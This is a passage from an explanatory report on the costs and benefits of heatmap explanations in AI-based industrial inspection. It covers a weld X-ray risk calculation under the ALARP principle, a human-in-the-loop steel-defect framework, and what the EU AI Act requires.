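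**Computing time.** At 5 seconds per circuit board, Deep SHAP, one of the slower methods, would need almost 14 hours to explain 10,000 boards. Explaining only the 244 flagged parts from the earlier example would take about 20 minutes, but then there are no explanation maps for the parts the system passed. The EXPLAIN Project says that some explanation methods need their own preprocessing and training, and therefore suggests running them as separate services. This makes it easier to add computing power but gives the factory another service to monitor.

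**Revalidation.** A map's faithfulness depends on the network as well as the explanation method, so the manufacturer has to retest both the maps and the verdicts after every update. The EXPLAIN Project recommends judging the two separately, and its software registers and monitors explainers alongside models. According to the project's partners, retraining a complex model can take hours or days, and checking the new maps adds to that time.

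**Training.** Inspectors have to learn what the colours represent and how to interpret unmarked areas and misplaced highlights. Oppermann and colleagues warn of "explanation fatigue" if a system keeps repeating what people already know. They propose adapting the explanations to the user's experience, which would add more settings.

**Conflicts between map and verdict.** The most dangerous conflict is a "defective" verdict when the map highlights an intact area. A sensible rule would be to search the whole part before overruling the verdict, then store the image, the map and the version numbers of the network and the explanation software so that an engineer can look for patterns. Users in the EXPLAIN Project's circuit-board case thought an unclear or incorrect map might mean that the network had misread the image, and suggested adding such images to the training set. The guidebook also cautions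 that operators may label similar cases differently, so somebody has to check their feedback before the network learns from it.

Researchers have measured only some of these costs:

| Cost | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Computing time | Several, from milliseconds to many seconds per image |
| Choosing settings | Effects on the maps, but not engineers' time |
| Revalidating the maps | None for the staff time involved |
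| Training inspectors | None in a factory |
| Handling conflicts | Effects on errors in laboratory tests, but not the cost of a procedure |

Dvorak and colleagues add that testing explanations with real users on real tasks gives the most useful results but costs the most. A company may therefore be tempted to skip this testing, even though no other test could show whether the explanation layer is worth having.

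### What the layer may save

Highlights probably save inspectors little time in reviewing parts. The Siemens workers were not significantly faster with heatmaps, and even correctly placed boxes saved only about two seconds per chocolate mould. In the earlier example of 10,000 parts, 40 of the flagged parts have a correct highlight. If inspectors search the whole part whenever the highlighted area shows no defect, they save time only on those 40, which at two seconds each is about 80 seconds in total.

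Fewer mistakes could be worth much more. If heatmaps were as effective as they were at Siemens in stopping inspectors from approving correctly flagged defects, the factory in the example would catch about four more defects per 10,000 parts. Catching four faulty brake controllers could easily pay for the extra software, but catching four badly printed shavers would hardly do so. This estimate assumes that the factory's heatmaps are as good as the anomaly maps at Siemens, but attribution maps of a deep network may not be.

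The savings in debugging are harder to estimate, and none of the projects described earlier compared engineers' time with and without heatmaps. An engineer may save days of guessing if a few maps show that the network reacts to a reflection, but may also lose days by following an unfaithful map. Debugging doesn't require a map for every part, so a company could get this benefit without installing heatmaps on the line.

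### Calculating the risk of a weld-inspection network

Safety assurance involves estimating how much harm a system could do, judging how certain that estimate is, and deciding whether it is worth reducing the risk further. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this for a network that reads X-ray images of welds. The team includes staff from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

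ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle of UK safety regulation. It requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be out of proportion to the benefit.

The network sorts welds into four classes: no anomaly, cracking, porosity (gas pores) and lack of penetration, where the weld metal doesn't reach all the way through the joint. The team tested it on 246 images. For each true condition s of the weld, they calculated

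expected cost(s) = Σ P(output | s) × cost(output, s)

where the sum runs over the four possible outputs. Each error gets its own price. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary repair, while a missed crack may lead to a leak or a rupture.

The probabilities are calculated from the test results, with an allowance for the small number of images. The network passed 2 of 64 cracked welds as sound, or 3.1%. The team's Bayesian method adds one imaginary test image for each of the four outputs, so the estimate becomes (2 + 1) ÷ (64 + 4) = 4.4%. For lack of penetration, the network classified all 60 images correctly, but the estimated chance of passing such a weld as sound is still 1 in 64. The method also gives a range of plausible values around each estimate, which narrows as more images are tested.

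Under the paper's assumptions, an unrepaired crack costs £48,750 on average. Multiplying this by 4.4% gives about £2,150 per cracked weld. Repairs and confusion with other defects add roughly £1,000, which gives the figure for cracking in the second column below.

| True condition | Inspector checks everything | Network decides alone | Inspector checks predicted cracks and lack of penetration |
|---|---|---|---|
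| No anomaly | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

Sending only the suspicious welds to an inspector (last column) is the cheapest option for sound welds because the inspector catches some of the false alarms. It does nothing for missed defects, since nobody checks a weld that the network has passed. The best choice therefore depends on the share of welds that are sound. If the three defects are equally common, this option is cheaper than checking every weld when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

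The calculation assumes that human inspectors never make mistakes. Di Francesco and colleagues call this unrealistic, but chose it so that the network would be compared with the best possible inspector. A real inspector's mistakes would raise the costs in the first column.

The cheapest option may still fail the ALARP test. Suppose 900 of 1,000 welds are sound and the other 100 are split equally among the three defects. Checking only the suspicious welds then costs about £391 per weld, compared with £500 for checking everything, but the network would pass about two welds with a crack or lack of penetration on average. ALARP requires the safer option unless its extra cost is out of proportion. The company would therefore have to argue that £109 per weld is too much to pay to avoid those two misses.

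The team also calculated what further testing would be worth. For every 100 welds with lack of penetration, knowing the network's error rates perfectly would be worth at most £5,107, because the network might turn out to miss so few of these welds that it could safely replace the inspector. For sound welds, more testing is worth almost nothing, because the third option would very probably remain the cheapest whatever the results. Di Francesco and colleagues consider the ALARP point reached when further testing costs more than it is worth.

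#### What the saliency maps contributed

The team obtained these figures without heatmaps, which it applied separately to one X-ray image of a weld with lack of penetration. Both a plain gradient map and Grad-CAM highlighted the dark horizontal line where weld metal was missing. The team also altered the image pixel by pixel until the network changed its answer to "no anomaly", and some of the changes fell on the same dark area.

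Di Francesco and colleagues count the match as evidence that the network classifies welds for valid reasons. This evidence is weak because it comes from a single correctly classified image, in the only class where the network made no test errors. Maps of the two missed cracks, or of the seven porous welds that the network misclassified as sound, would have been more informative. The researchers themselves warn against judging risk from "cherry picked" examples.

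The error rates hold only for welds and X-ray images like those in the test, a limit that the calculation leaves out. Maps can't replace the numbers, but they could help show where the test may be inadequate. If many maps highlighted a marker on the film, for example, the engineer would have reason to doubt that the rates apply at another site that uses different markers. The next step would be to test the network on images from that site and recalculate the risk.

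### Combining uncertainty, explanations and two networks

Wiggerthale and Reich (2025), in *Human in the Loop Visual Inspection for Safety Critical Systems*, give heatmaps a more active role. Their framework uses three checks:

- Uncertainty: each network judges the image several times with random parts of it switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. If the answers vary a lot, the system warns the operator.
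- Diversity: two networks of different designs, trained on different halves of the images, judge each part. The system also warns if they disagree.
- Explanation: a person looks at Grad-CAM maps from both networks to see whether they highlight the defect.

They tested this on photographs of hot-rolled steel with six kinds of surface defect. The first two checks flagged 22 of 144 images that were not used to train the networks. The team then looked at the maps for the other 122 and found 13 more in which the highlights missed the defect.

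Most of the 35 images had a strong change in brightness from one side to the other. The team added artificial brightness gradients to the training images and retrained both networks. The weaker network's accuracy rose from 95.2% to 98.8%, while the stronger one, already at 99.1%, did not improve.

This is a good example of how maps can be used in debugging. The automatic warnings flagged some of the difficult images, the maps led to others, and retraining tested the suspected cause. But the maps may not have been necessary. Wiggerthale and Reich don't report whether the networks had misclassified any of the 13 extra images, and the uneven lighting might have been obvious from the 22 photographs that the warnings had already flagged.

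In the final result, after the team also set brightness limits for each class, accuracy was 98.65% and the warnings caught every wrong classification, but there were very few errors to catch. Of the collection's 1,800 images, 1,656 were set aside for training, leaving 144, and the team had already used 144 unseen images to improve the networks. If the final test used images from this remainder, it contained at most about two errors, and the networks' designers had probably seen those images before.

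The paper also concludes that no defective part would have passed quality control. The data can't show this, because every image in the collection contains a defect and the networks only had to classify its type. A factory needs to know how often the networks would pass a defective sheet and how often they would flag a good one.

If warnings were as frequent as in the first round (22 of 144 images), operators would have to check about 1,500 of every 10,000 parts. The system also needs more computation. If each of the two networks judged every part 20 times, the system would need 40 passes per part before drawing any map. Wiggerthale and Reich list speed and operators' acceptance among the questions they have yet to study.

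The three checks can also fail together. If all the training images came from the same camera and lamp, both networks might learn the same shortcut and agree with high confidence. The maps might then be the only warning, but in the factory design the automatic alarms depend on uncertainty and disagreement, and a person checks only a random sample of maps, for example once per shift. A shortcut that affects one part in a thousand could easily go unnoticed for weeks.

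### Whether the law requires a heatmap

The two articles of the EU's AI Act that bear most directly on explanations apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. As quoted by the EXPLAIN Project, Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable users to interpret the system's output". Article 14 requires "effective oversight by natural persons" and mentions the available interpretation tools as something to consider.

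Neither passage names heatmaps. A manufacturer might use one to help meet these requirements, but a well-tested confidence score, clear acceptance limits and a list of the defects the system tends to miss could help the person in charge at least as much. The quoted wording requires only that people can interpret the output and use it properly, although Ahangar and colleagues write that the Act makes explainability mandatory for high-risk industrial systems. The guidebook cites a European Parliament page from 2023 for these passages, so a company should check them against the current official text.

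Whether an inspection system counts as high-risk depends on its use. Wiggerthale and Reich, who are computer scientists and not offering a legal opinion, write that many industrial uses are not high-risk, but that inspecting safety components for critical infrastructure is. The obligations for using the same network could therefore differ between checking shaver prints and checking parts for a power station. If the camera system also controls a safety function of a machine, such as stopping it when a person comes too close, the manufacturer should also examine the EU's Machinery Regulation.

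Wiggerthale and Reich map their framework to seven articles of the AI Act. They use heatmaps and uncertainty estimates mainly for transparency and human oversight. The other five articles cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, and accuracy and robustness. A company with convincing heatmaps but no record of how it collected its images would still have to do most of the work those five articles require.

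Guidance for particular industries can be more specific. The draft *Annex 22* for medicines manufacturing names heatmaps, but as part of the test record, so the inspector on the line might never see one. In aviation, EASA treats explanations for development separately from those for operation, so a heatmap that suits one purpose may not suit the other.
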